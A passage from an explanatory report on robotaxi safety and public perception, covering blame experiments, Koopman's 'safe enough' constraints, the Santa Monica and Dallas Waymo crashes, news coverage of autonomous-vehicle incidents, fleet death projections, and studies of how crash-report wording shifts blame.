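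Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents for *Trust in the wild* (2026) and found that 82% of robotaxi passengers trusted the cars to be safe, compared with fewer than half of non-passengers. They also found that 45% of passengers worried about malfunctions, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists. Riding may have reassured passengers, but people who already trusted the cars were probably more likely to try one. The survey measured trust, so it doesn't show whether experienced riders still want a robotaxi to be safer than a human taxi driver.

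## Blame, and crashes that a person would have avoided

Even people who accept that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers may turn against them after a single crash. An average crash rate doesn't show who was to blame for that crash, or whether a person would have avoided it. Psychologists have tested how people divide blame between human drivers and machines. Their results conflict, partly because the studies covered different kinds of car.

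### When a person and the software share the driving

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to read short accounts of a car killing a pedestrian. Some of the cars had two drivers, one to steer and one to monitor and step in, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

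The table shows average ratings from one of the studies, for cases in which the car should have swerved but did not. The ratings come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

| Who drove | Who monitored | Blame on the person in the car | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | nobody | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person | machine | 72.8 | 48.5 |
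| Machine | person | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine | nobody | 32.6 | 75.6 |

When a person and a machine shared the driving and both failed to act, participants blamed the person more. They blamed the machine 16 to 27 points less than when it made the same mistake driving alone. When only one of the two drivers made the mistake of steering into a pedestrian whom the other would not have hit, participants blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between person and machine.

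The extra blame on the person shrank in later studies, from about 17 points in the first two to 11 when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and to less than 3 when YouGov showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues still worried that juries would be too lenient with the makers of these cars.

In 2021, Peng Liu, who led the Tianjin survey, and a colleague, Du, found the opposite bias, also for cars that a person supervises. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed automation that caused a crash, and its maker, more than they blamed a human driver who caused one. They also thought victims deserved more compensation when the automation was at fault, whether the crash injured or killed them. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke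 stronger negative feelings.

The two findings are partly compatible, because Liu and Du asked about crashes with one culprit and Awad and colleagues' main result is about crashes with two. But Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference for crashes with one culprit. Liu and Du's wording may explain the disagreement. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out that Liu and Du described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the person's as "inattentiveness", which are different mistakes.

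These results matter for driver-assistance cars, but they say little about robotaxis, which have no human driver to share the blame.

### When nobody is driving

The first and last rows of the table compare an ordinary car with a fully driverless one. Participants blamed the human driver (75.7) and the machine (75.6) almost equally, so they did not hold the machine to a higher standard for an obvious mistake.

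Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University tested less obvious cases. They showed 206 British participants six illustrated incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, a crash without injuries and a crash with injuries. Half the participants read that the driver was an experienced person with an "impeccable safety record", and the other half read that it was an autonomous system with an equally good record. In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the system more than the person for the same events, but only when there was a crash.

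In the sixth incident, which involved pedestrians who had just got off a bus, participants blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected people expect a human driver to realise that bus passengers may cross the road. They tested this with another 200 people by changing how much warning the driver had. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In another, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road.

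Participants blamed the autonomous system more when there was little warning, and the human driver more when there was plenty. They seemed to expect machines to react faster and people to anticipate better. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 trial judges descriptions of crashes that were identical except for whether a person or a computer was driving. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving car and treated the injuries it caused as more serious.

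Most of the driverless-car studies suggest that people blame the machine more than a human driver, but Awad and colleagues' result is an exception. In their case, the car could have swerved and killed nobody, so there was little doubt about fault. People may be harder on machines mainly when it is unclear whether anyone did anything wrong, as in many real crashes.

### Crashes the robotaxi did not cause

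People also blame parties who had no control over a crash. In Awad and colleagues' study, participants gave a rating of 36 to the maker of an ordinary car whose human driver killed someone, and 33 to the person in the driverless car, who had not been driving. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, which found that people held robotaxi passengers more responsible for hurting a pedestrian than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither was driving.

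In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided the blame for crashes involving a vehicle and a pedestrian. When the car was fully driverless, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. The government received more blame when the crash was severe, which gives officials a reason to be cautious about granting permits.

A company may therefore have to pay for crashes that other people cause. Marchant and Bazzi argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) that juries may hold manufacturers liable even for accidents their driverless cars did not cause, because a lawyer can claim that a better-designed car would have avoided them.

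Philip Koopman, the engineer who proposed the hundredfold design target, thinks it is right to ask whether the robotaxi could have avoided the crash. If another driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, the other driver is at fault, but the robotaxi may have detected the other car in time to stop and failed to. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, would count that as a safety failure, because blaming the other driver does nothing to prevent the next crash. Companies reasonably object that hindsight makes almost any crash look avoidable, so he asks only that the robotaxi do as well as a skilled human driving defensively.

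### "Would I have avoided it?"

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will apply a cruder version of this test. After each dramatic crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it. If they think so, the company will lose the argument, however safe its cars are on average. People won't give it credit for the crashes its cars prevented, because nobody can point to a crash that didn't happen. The better-than-average effect also makes people likely to overestimate their own ability to avoid the crash.

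Koopman applies this test to a crash in San Francisco in 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged her along the street. He identifies five failures. An inattentive or shocked person might have failed in some of the same ways, such as by not slowing for someone in a crosswalk or not calling emergency services. But no reasonable driver would have forgotten about a person under the car, and Koopman guesses that people find this failure the hardest to forgive.

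He also imagines robotaxis that are a thousand times as safe as human drivers. Annual American road deaths would fall from 40,000 to 40, but each of the 40 would be horrific and would look like deliberate killing if a person had been driving. He considers this unlikely and accepts that the benefit might still justify the cars, but he argues that a company that relies only on its average safety has no good answer to such a crash.

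Koopman offers examples rather than survey data, so his prediction about the public remains a hypothesis. The Cardiff experiments partly support it, because participants judged the machine by what they expected a person or a computer to manage. But they were more forgiving of the machine when the danger was foreseeable, and Koopman thinks a human driver's judgement is most valuable in those situations. He also expects people to become more tolerant if robotaxis eventually prove 10 or 100 times as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths.

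Courts face a similar choice. They could apply a legal test based on a competent human driver either to a single crash or to a system's overall performance, according to a 2020 article in Fortune. A car that is much safer than people on average might pass the test on overall performance but fail it on a single crash.

### A low average as one constraint among several

In his 2026 essay on what "safe enough" means, Koopman argues that no single number can settle the matter. He borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often look for an option that meets all their requirements instead of the best possible one. For Koopman, an acceptable robotaxi must:

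- cause no more harm overall than comparable human driving (a positive risk balance);
- avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver;
- not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users;
- have no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to a recall;
- follow traffic rules unless a reasonable driver would also break them;
- not behave in ways that could cost a person their licence;
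- conform to industry safety standards;
- not make transport as a whole more dangerous, for instance by drawing people away from buses and trains.

A fleet can't make up for failing one constraint by doing better on another. Koopman compares this to being shut in a room for several days, where extra air is no substitute for water. He thinks a fleet that meets every constraint need not be held back until it is perfect.

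Koopman uses a hypothetical to show why the first constraint isn't enough. Every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight, and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in marked crosswalks near schools, killed by robotaxis that were speeding and had just run a red light. The fleet's k of 4 is close to what the Tianjin respondents asked for. Koopman still expects the headlines to be about the children, and thinks the public would be right to object.

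The example is an extreme case of a risk hot spot, a pattern of incidents that share a cause or a type of victim. Hot spots don't have to involve deaths. Koopman's examples include driving into flood water, blocking fire engines and passing stopped school buses, which Waymo's cars have done in Austin. The industry uses the same idea when it advertises that computers never drive drunk, since drunk driving is a hot spot for human drivers.

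A fleet can also shift risk from the people inside its cars to the people outside. In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the cars kill three times as many pedestrians as cars do now. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600 a year. Total deaths would still be far below 40,000, for a k of about 1.8, but people too poor to ride would be in much more danger.

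### Does this excuse blocking a net gain?

One objection to Koopman's constraints is that they could justify banning a technology that saves lives. In his first example, a ban would spare the 10,000 children but bring back 40,000 other deaths a year. Koopman calls such objections "overly simplistic" and replies that acceptance will depend on whether a reasonable driver would have avoided the crashes. His reply may explain why the public would reject the fleet, but it doesn't show that a ban would be right.

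Regulators rarely have to choose between leaving a fleet as it is and banning it. When crashes share a cause, one remedy may address them all. If robotaxis were killing children near schools, regulators could keep them away from schools until the company had fixed the fault. That would prevent most of those deaths and keep most of the fleet's other benefits. So a cluster of such crashes is usually a better argument for a narrow restriction than for a ban.

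The pedestrian example is harder because no simple restriction would help. Banning the fleet would save about 15,000 pedestrians a year but lead to about 32,000 other deaths. Someone who counts only deaths would keep the fleet. Someone who thinks it unfair to endanger people who get none of the benefit might ban it, but would have to accept many more deaths overall. Koopman would accept saving fewer lives at first, with a fleet that meets the other constraints, and reduce deaths further over time.

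Koopman's approach also depends on where each threshold lies. If the thresholds were very strict, a trivial failure could outweigh thousands of lives saved, and any group with its own constraint would have a veto. Koopman tries to avoid this by comparing robotaxis with reasonable human drivers and objecting only to a "substantive" increase in risk for any group. But he doesn't say how large an increase is substantive, or what regulators should do when a fleet has driven too few miles to tell.

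### The Santa Monica crash

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 shows how the judgment of a robotaxi crash can depend on which human driver the robotaxi is compared with. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. At about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned into a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and ran between it and a large SUV into the Waymo's path.

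The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters for a child. If the car and the human brake equally hard, the human reacting about a quarter of a second later could account for that difference.

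The modelled driver is never impaired and is always looking at the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) acknowledges that no such person exists. In that respect the comparison is demanding, because most real drivers would probably have reacted more slowly. The Robot Report noted that outsiders could not easily check the 14 mph figure because Waymo had not released a video. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release one.

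The more serious objection is that the model covers only how a driver reacts once the danger is visible. Koopman told Axios that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route, and so would not have needed an emergency stop. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driving with appropriate caution. Its opening document (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the crash.

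A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed mattered. If a car brakes as hard as the Waymo did, over the same distance, then in miles per hour:

impact speed² = starting speed² − (17² − 6²)

By this formula, a car initially going 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, and one going 25 mph, the legal limit, would have hit her at about 19 mph. The second figure is too low, because the faster car would have traveled farther before it began to brake. A person reacts more slowly than the software, so a human driver would have had to be going slower than 15 mph to be sure of stopping.

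Waymo's car therefore probably did better than a typical driver at the speed limit, and worse than a very cautious driver with equally fast reactions. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the car by comparing it with typical drivers, saying that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have done more harm. Koopman relies on the comparison with a very cautious driver in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, where he argues that such claims can "ring hollow".

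Local opinion was also divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported calls to suspend the service and said some local advocates defended the company. The Cardiff experiments suggest one reason for the split. People may think mainly about reaction speed if they picture a child darting out from behind an SUV, but about what a driver should have foreseen if they picture a school at drop-off time.

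### Why one error counts against the whole fleet

A court can take away a dangerous driver's licence without affecting other drivers, but a robotaxi has no individual driver to punish, so people who want a culprit can blame only the company and its fleet. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collected comments to regulators in which San Francisco residents complained that the police could not cite the cars for traffic offences. One wrote that "there is no punishment for an AV killing someone", whereas a drunk driver would at least face charges.

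Treating the fleet as one driver also makes technical sense. Waymo calls its software "the Waymo Driver", and cars with the same version would probably make the same mistake in the same situation. If one car drives too fast past a school, the others are likely to do so too until engineers change the software.

A fleet drives far more than any person, so it can't keep a clean record the way a person can. Waymo's cars drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 500,000 a day. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, which the fleet covers in less than two days. If the fleet made a certain mistake at the same rate per mile as a person who makes it once in a lifetime, it would make that mistake about four times a week.

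Counting offences as if one person had committed them would therefore be unfair, and Koopman admits that licence points are hard to apply to many cars that effectively share one driver. Counting offences per mile is fairer for isolated mistakes, but it works less well for a fault that may be rare per mile but is certain to recur whenever the same conditions do.

The blame may spread to other companies. In the first Cardiff experiment, participants' trust in an autonomous system after a crash correlated strongly (about 0.6) with their earlier trust in the technology. For human drivers, the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that people judge a human driver as an individual but an autonomous system as an example of its technology. This could protect a company's reputation among people who already like robotaxis, but it could also let a rival's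 crash damage that reputation.

Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a mistake in every car at once. Riggs told KQED that a fleet that receives such fixes "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". That depends on the company finding the real cause and the fix working in every similar situation. Until both happen, a crash that would be one person's lapse if a human were driving is a reason to worry about every car running the same software.

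## Which crashes become news as a fleet grows

People can hold one error against a whole fleet only if they hear about it, and most people hear about crashes from the news. Journalists favour events that are unusual or involve a well-known name. Robotaxi crashes usually meet both criteria, so the news makes the harm they cause more visible than the far greater harm from human drivers, whose fatal crashes usually meet neither. As fleets grow, journalists will also have more robotaxi crashes to report, unless crashes per mile fall as fast as mileage rises.

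### Why robotaxi crashes stand out

In August 2026, a driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely. Such a collision between two ordinary cars would hardly make the news, but the local paper Westword covered this one in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026), while Waymo was finishing its tests in the city.

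A crash involving a Waymo can also make news far away. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) covered a crash in Los Angeles. According to Waymo, a car hit a woman who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. Someone who read only the headline would not learn that the other car had hit her.

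Fatal crashes involving human drivers are too common to be surprising. On August 9, 2026, a car hit and killed a 64-year-old woman in Austin, two days after an SUV in Dallas threw a pedestrian into a Waymo. Austin Police's *Traffic Fatality in the 8500 block of North Lamar Boulevard* (2026) records the Austin crash as the city's 50th fatal crash of the year. By then, Waymo's cars had been in three fatal crashes in all cities combined.

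One issue of Axios Dallas (2026), a local newsletter, shows the difference. Its main article on August 19 was about how to measure robotaxi safety, and it mentioned the Dallas death from 12 days earlier and quoted Waymo's condolences. Further down, the newsletter gave one sentence to a wrong-way driver in Fort Worth who had set off crashes that killed three people the day before. A single newsletter is weak evidence, and the main article also gave figures favourable to Waymo.

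Robotaxi crashes are also easier for journalists to find, because companies must report them to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. IIHS adds that companies are more likely than ordinary people to report every crash they should, because breaking the rules could damage their business.

Heavy coverage could hide a real safety gain from someone who judges by the news alone. If each robotaxi death gets v times as much coverage as a death caused by a human driver, then:

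apparent safety factor = k ÷ v

If robotaxis are five times as safe as human drivers but each death gets 20 times as much coverage, robotaxi deaths would get four times as much coverage per mile driven as other road deaths. The 20 is only an example, and a real estimate would require counting articles about both kinds of crash, matched for city and severity.

### What content analyses have found

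Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser, in *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*, analysed all 359 articles they found about autonomous driving published in five leading German newspapers and news sites between May 2017 and October 2018. They rated the tone of each headline and article, counted the arguments for and against the technology, and compared articles from the 14 days after an accident with the rest.

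Most of the coverage was neutral, including about 70% of headlines and 74% of articles, and 59% of articles mentioned at least one opportunity, compared with 35% that mentioned a risk. Among those that took a side, headlines were more often negative and articles more often positive, so people who only skim headlines would get a worse impression of the technology than people who read on. That could matter, because in an earlier experiment negative headlines made people less willing to use a driverless car.

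In the two weeks after an accident, the tone of articles became more negative, especially in headlines. The association between a recent accident and tone was modest, at 0.23 for headlines and 0.15 for whole articles on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). The balance of arguments did not change, but the articles were slightly more detailed.

The number of articles rose in September 2017, January 2018 and March 2018, and Jelinski and colleagues think accidents were the most likely reason. In January a Tesla hit a parked fire engine. In March an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and another Tesla was in a fatal crash five days later. None of these was a robotaxi, because the Teslas were driver-assistance cars and the Uber had a safety driver. 42% of the articles did not mention how automated the cars were, and many readers may not have known how they differed from robotaxis.

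A second German team, Taddicken and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 540 newspaper and magazine articles from 2014 to 2017. Coverage was mostly positive, but positive assessments became less common after an accident.

Jelinski and colleagues collected only articles about autonomous driving, so their results don't show how coverage of autonomous-vehicle crashes compares with coverage of ordinary ones. They also wanted to record whether articles compared machines with human drivers, but dropped the question because their coders disagreed too often.

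Existing databases of AI failures can't fill this gap. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined one of them, the AI Incident Database, in *From Incidents to Insights*. This public collection relies mainly on news articles, and in March 2025 it held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with 1 to 58 reports per incident and an average of about five. Those numbers partly reflect who sends articles in, since a handful of people had submitted hundreds each and most had submitted only one. The database also excludes ordinary crashes, because an incident must involve an AI system.

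### When a small event looks like a warning

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. They argued that journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary people all select and interpret information about an event as they pass it on. The public's reaction can then lead to lost sales, lawsuits and stricter rules, and these effects may spread from one company to a whole industry. The process can also work in reverse, so that a serious risk attracts little attention.

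An event is more likely to alarm people if they take it as a signal of a wider danger. In Slovic's standard comparison, a train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting concern, because people think they understand railways. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor may change public opinion even if nobody dies, because people take it as a sign that experts don't have the technology under control.

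The death of KitKat, a cat who lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District, fits this description. A Waymo ran over him in October 2025. Human drivers kill cats every day without political consequences, but Jackie Fielder, a city supervisor, responded to KitKat's death by calling for local votes on whether to allow driverless cars. *Waymo boss says people will “accept” if driverless cars kill someone* lists the cat among the problems with robotaxis. Similarly, Fortune's (2023) article on an earlier death, of a small dog hit by a Waymo in San Francisco, went on to discuss Waymo's and Cruise's plans to expand and city officials' doubts about safety.

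According to Slotkin, a substation fire on December 20, 2025 cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before the car proceeds. That evening, the cars sent requests faster than the staff could answer them, so many stopped and waited. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without crashing.

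About 100 Americans died on the roads on the day of the power cut, if it was an average day. Many of those deaths probably made the local news, but as separate stories. The stranded robotaxis were a single event with a single cause, in one city, and people could film them.

The power cut was also more informative than the cat's death. One dead cat is almost no evidence about how often robotaxis hit animals, but the stranded cars exposed a weakness that crash rates don't measure. After an earthquake, robotaxis stopped in the road waiting for remote staff could delay ambulances across a city.

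In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quotes a statement that the blockage was "resolved quickly" and had no significant effect on patient care. The article also presents the delay as part of a pattern by linking it to earlier complaints about emergency vehicles and to Waymo's recall over school buses.

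Kasperson and colleagues' framework is more useful for explaining public alarm afterwards than for predicting it. Almost any reaction can count as amplified or muted, depending on how large someone thinks it should have been. And because robotaxis in a fleet share software, people can reasonably treat some failures as warnings about the other cars, so a strong reaction to a small event isn't necessarily a mistake.

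### The headlines about the Dallas death

The Dallas crash of August 7, 2026 was much harder to summarise in a headline. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on what Waymo and the police told reporters. A man was crossing outside a crosswalk when an SUV going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him and threw him about 30 feet. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 24 mph. It had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed in case he crossed into its lane. It was going 5 mph when he hit its left rear side, and it then stopped. He died in hospital. The police said nobody was at fault.

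Several news outlets described these events in the right order, including Fox 4 in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026) and CBS News in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). But Fox 4 also used the headline "Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo", which gives the two vehicles equal weight and names only the Waymo. The CBS page's web address includes "waymo involved deadly crash" and doesn't mention the car that hit the man first.

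Trade journalists named Waymo first and then cleared it of fault. One headline was *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). Alvarez needed the brackets because "involved in" doesn't indicate cause. A man hit the Waymo, but the phrase would also be accurate if the Waymo had run him over at full speed or had been parked.

None of these headlines used "kills", and the word would have been misleading. Templeton argues that contact with the side of a car going 5 mph is unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries. But the article about Waymo's boss used "killed" for the cat, which the robotaxi itself had run over. In these examples, at least, journalists chose the verb based on what the car had done rather than how serious the outcome was.

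An automated summary from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was less careful. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents, and its entry *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* lists "involvement in a fatal collision" among the harms that Waymo cars in San Francisco and Dallas "have caused". The OECD says such entries don't represent its official views. Still, anyone counting harms from this summary would blame the Waymo for a death, though the police did not.

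### How many deaths a growing fleet would produce

Even a very safe fleet will be in fatal crashes if it drives far enough:

expected deaths a year = miles driven a year × human death rate ÷ k

If robotaxis did all American driving, about 3.3 trillion miles a year, even a k of 100 would leave about one death a day.

The table applies the 2025 death rate to fleets of different sizes, starting with one that drives about as much as Waymo's. The last column shows the k that would keep deaths to 10 a year, a limit chosen only for illustration.

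| Robotaxi miles a year | Deaths at k = 1 | Deaths at k = 5 | Deaths at k = 100 | k needed for 10 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million (about Waymo's pace in 2026) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 billion | 22 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 33 billion (1% of US driving) | 366 | 73 | 3.7 | 37 |
| 333 billion (10%) | 3,664 | 733 | 37 | 366 |
| 3.3 trillion (all US driving) | 36,640 | 7,328 | 366 | 3,664 |

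At k = 5, a fleet of Waymo's present size would have about one death every two years, and a fleet ten times as large would have more than four a year. In 2025 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that the company plans for "when", not "whether", one of its cars kills someone. The remark sounded callous to many people, and *So clearly evil* (Weedston, 2025) describes the backlash. But the formula implies that any company that keeps growing should expect a death eventually.

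The number of deaths in the news could be higher than the table suggests, because journalists also cover fatal crashes that other drivers cause.

Injury crashes are much more common. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, 200 million miles a year would produce about 134, or one every two or three days. Ten times the mileage would produce nearly four a day, with no change in safety.

The last column of the table is a simple model of public tolerance. It assumes that people will put up with a fixed number of publicised deaths a year, however much robotaxis drive. In general:

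required k = miles driven a year × human death rate × share of deaths publicised ÷ publicised deaths tolerated

If the news covers every death, the required k rises in proportion to mileage. A company whose mileage grew tenfold would have to become ten times as safe to keep the same standing with the public.

The model gives implausible results for both small and very large fleets. For a fleet of Waymo's present size, it implies that people would accept cars more than four times as deadly as human drivers, because such cars would cause only 10 deaths a year. But Uber's and Cruise's programmes each lost public confidence after a single notorious crash. For a fleet that did all American driving, the model requires a k of more than 3,600, although Americans now live with 100 road deaths a day. Tolerance seems to depend on the kind of crash and how familiar the technology has become, as well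 as on the number of deaths.

### Does coverage fade?

The model also assumes that the news covers every death equally as robotaxis spread, which can't hold for a very large fleet. At k = 5, robotaxis doing all American driving would cause 20 deaths a day, and no national newsroom would give each one the attention the Dallas crash received. Journalists must already be selective about less serious crashes. Westword counts more than 1,600 collisions involving Waymo since 2020, far more than national outlets would cover individually.

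The required k depends heavily on how fast coverage fades. If a death became half as likely to make the news each time mileage grew tenfold, the required k would rise fivefold each time instead of tenfold. After a thousandfold increase in mileage, it would be 125 times as high instead of 1,000 times. If the chance of publicity fell to a tenth each time, the required k would not rise at all.

The Dutch experiment on transport policy suggests that each driverless-car death counts for less once such deaths are common, so people may become less sensitive to them. Local news may also slow the rise in required safety, because residents don't necessarily see more crashes near home when a company grows by entering new cities. Some crashes do make the news in other cities, though, as the Los Angeles crash did in San Francisco.

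Expansion also brings robotaxis to cities where they are still new. A minor rear-end collision was news in Denver in 2026, six years after Waymo had started its driverless service in Phoenix. A good test of whether journalists get used to robotaxis would compare coverage of similar crashes in the same city each year after launch, and would separate crashes the robotaxi caused from those it did not. Without that separation, it is unclear whether headlines about Dallas were restrained because journalists had grown used to robotaxis or because this robotaxi had done little wrong.

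### The case for heavy coverage

Robotaxis haven't driven enough to establish how often they kill people, so single incidents can reveal dangers that the statistics can't yet show. Amy Witherite, an injury lawyer, makes this case in *Dallas didn't volunteer to be Waymo's test track* (2026), an opinion article for the Dallas Morning News. She describes a widely shared video of a Waymo running a red light, which the company attributed to a "heavily dimmed" signal. Waymo had also just paused its service in four cities because its cars could not cope safely with heavy rain and flooded roads. Residents have good reason to want to know about both problems even if nobody has been injured.

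Witherite's title also raises the issue of consent. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, according to the Texas Tribune, and new state rules were not due to take effect until May 2026. When Waymo began operating in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026, publicity was one of the few ways people there could pressure the company.

Scrutiny can include favorable coverage. When IIHS published its comparison with human drivers, TechSpot put the 68% reduction in crashes in its headline. The argument for scrutiny is much stronger for incidents involving floods, dead traffic lights and school buses than for crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind. People learn little about the software from coverage of such crashes, though it can reassure them if the headline makes clear who was at fault.

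A stronger reason for reporters to persist is that companies control much of the evidence. After the 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise did not tell the press or regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had been less than truthful. Waymo was more open about Dallas, and reporters could check part of its account against police statements and security camera footage. But only Waymo had the data to show when its car had detected the man.

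## What the wording of a crash report does to readers

The wording of a crash report affects whom readers blame for the crash. Researchers have shown this by giving people different versions of the same report, but most of these experiments used reports about ordinary cars. The few that used reports about driverless cars suggest that wording has only a small effect on how safe people think the cars are.

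### How local news describes ordinary crashes

*Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting* (Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues, 2019) analysed 200 American local news articles, half about crashes involving pedestrians and half about crashes involving cyclists. About a third of the sentences describing a crash, and half of the headlines, left out both the car and the driver, as in "A pedestrian was hit". Of the sentences that mentioned one or the other, 81% named the car. The driver did not appear in 27% of the articles.

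A third of the articles included a detail implying that the victim could have avoided the crash, such as crossing outside a crosswalk. None of them mentioned how far away the nearest crosswalk was.

Media researchers distinguish episodic framing, which presents an event as isolated, from thematic framing, which presents it as part of a pattern and adds statistics or context. Only 6% of the articles were mainly thematic, and 16% had any thematic element, such as the number of recent crashes in the area. None quoted a planner or traffic engineer.

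These percentages are approximate. The researchers did not reliably agree on which sentences left out the car and driver, or on which details implied that the victim could have avoided the crash. They also used the first 100 suitable articles of each kind instead of a random sample.

Ralph and colleagues suggest that reporters test a sentence by replacing "vehicle" with "hammer". "A hammer struck a pedestrian" sounds absurd because somebody must have swung the hammer. The test doesn't work for robotaxis, because nobody is driving and "A robotaxi hit a pedestrian" is accurate. A reporter who wants to name who is responsible must choose among the car, its software and the company, and "Waymo" can mean any of the three.

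### Three versions of one crash

Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, tested whether these habits influence readers. They randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three reports about an invented crash in which a driver killed a 46-year-old man. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary of the experiment, reproduces the texts:

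- The pedestrian-focused report had the headline "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side". It called the crash an accident and mentioned the man's dark clothing.
- The driver-focused report had the headline "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side". It called the event a crash and left out the clothing.
- The thematic report kept the driver-focused wording. It added that the man was the eighth pedestrian killed in the city that year, and that the street had fast traffic and too few streetlights.

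The driver-focused report reduced blame on the pedestrian by 30% and increased blame on the driver. Its readers were also more willing to punish him. The thematic report slightly reduced blame on the driver and increased blame on "other" factors, according to an extract from the researchers' paper in Streetsblog California's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019).

The thematic report also changed which remedies people wanted. Gizmodo Australia reported that 93.4% of the thematic report's readers supported infrastructure improvements, compared with about 85% of each of the other groups. They also favoured enforcement and lower speeds more than the other groups did, and an educational campaign less.

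However, the researchers changed the facts as well as the grammar. Dark clothing may make a pedestrian harder to see, so people who read about the clothing had some reason to blame the pedestrian more.

### The German replication

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany. Their first two reports gave almost the same facts, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of grammar. The third named the driver as the actor and added context.

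| | Usual wording | Driver as actor | Driver as actor, plus context |
|---|---|---|---|
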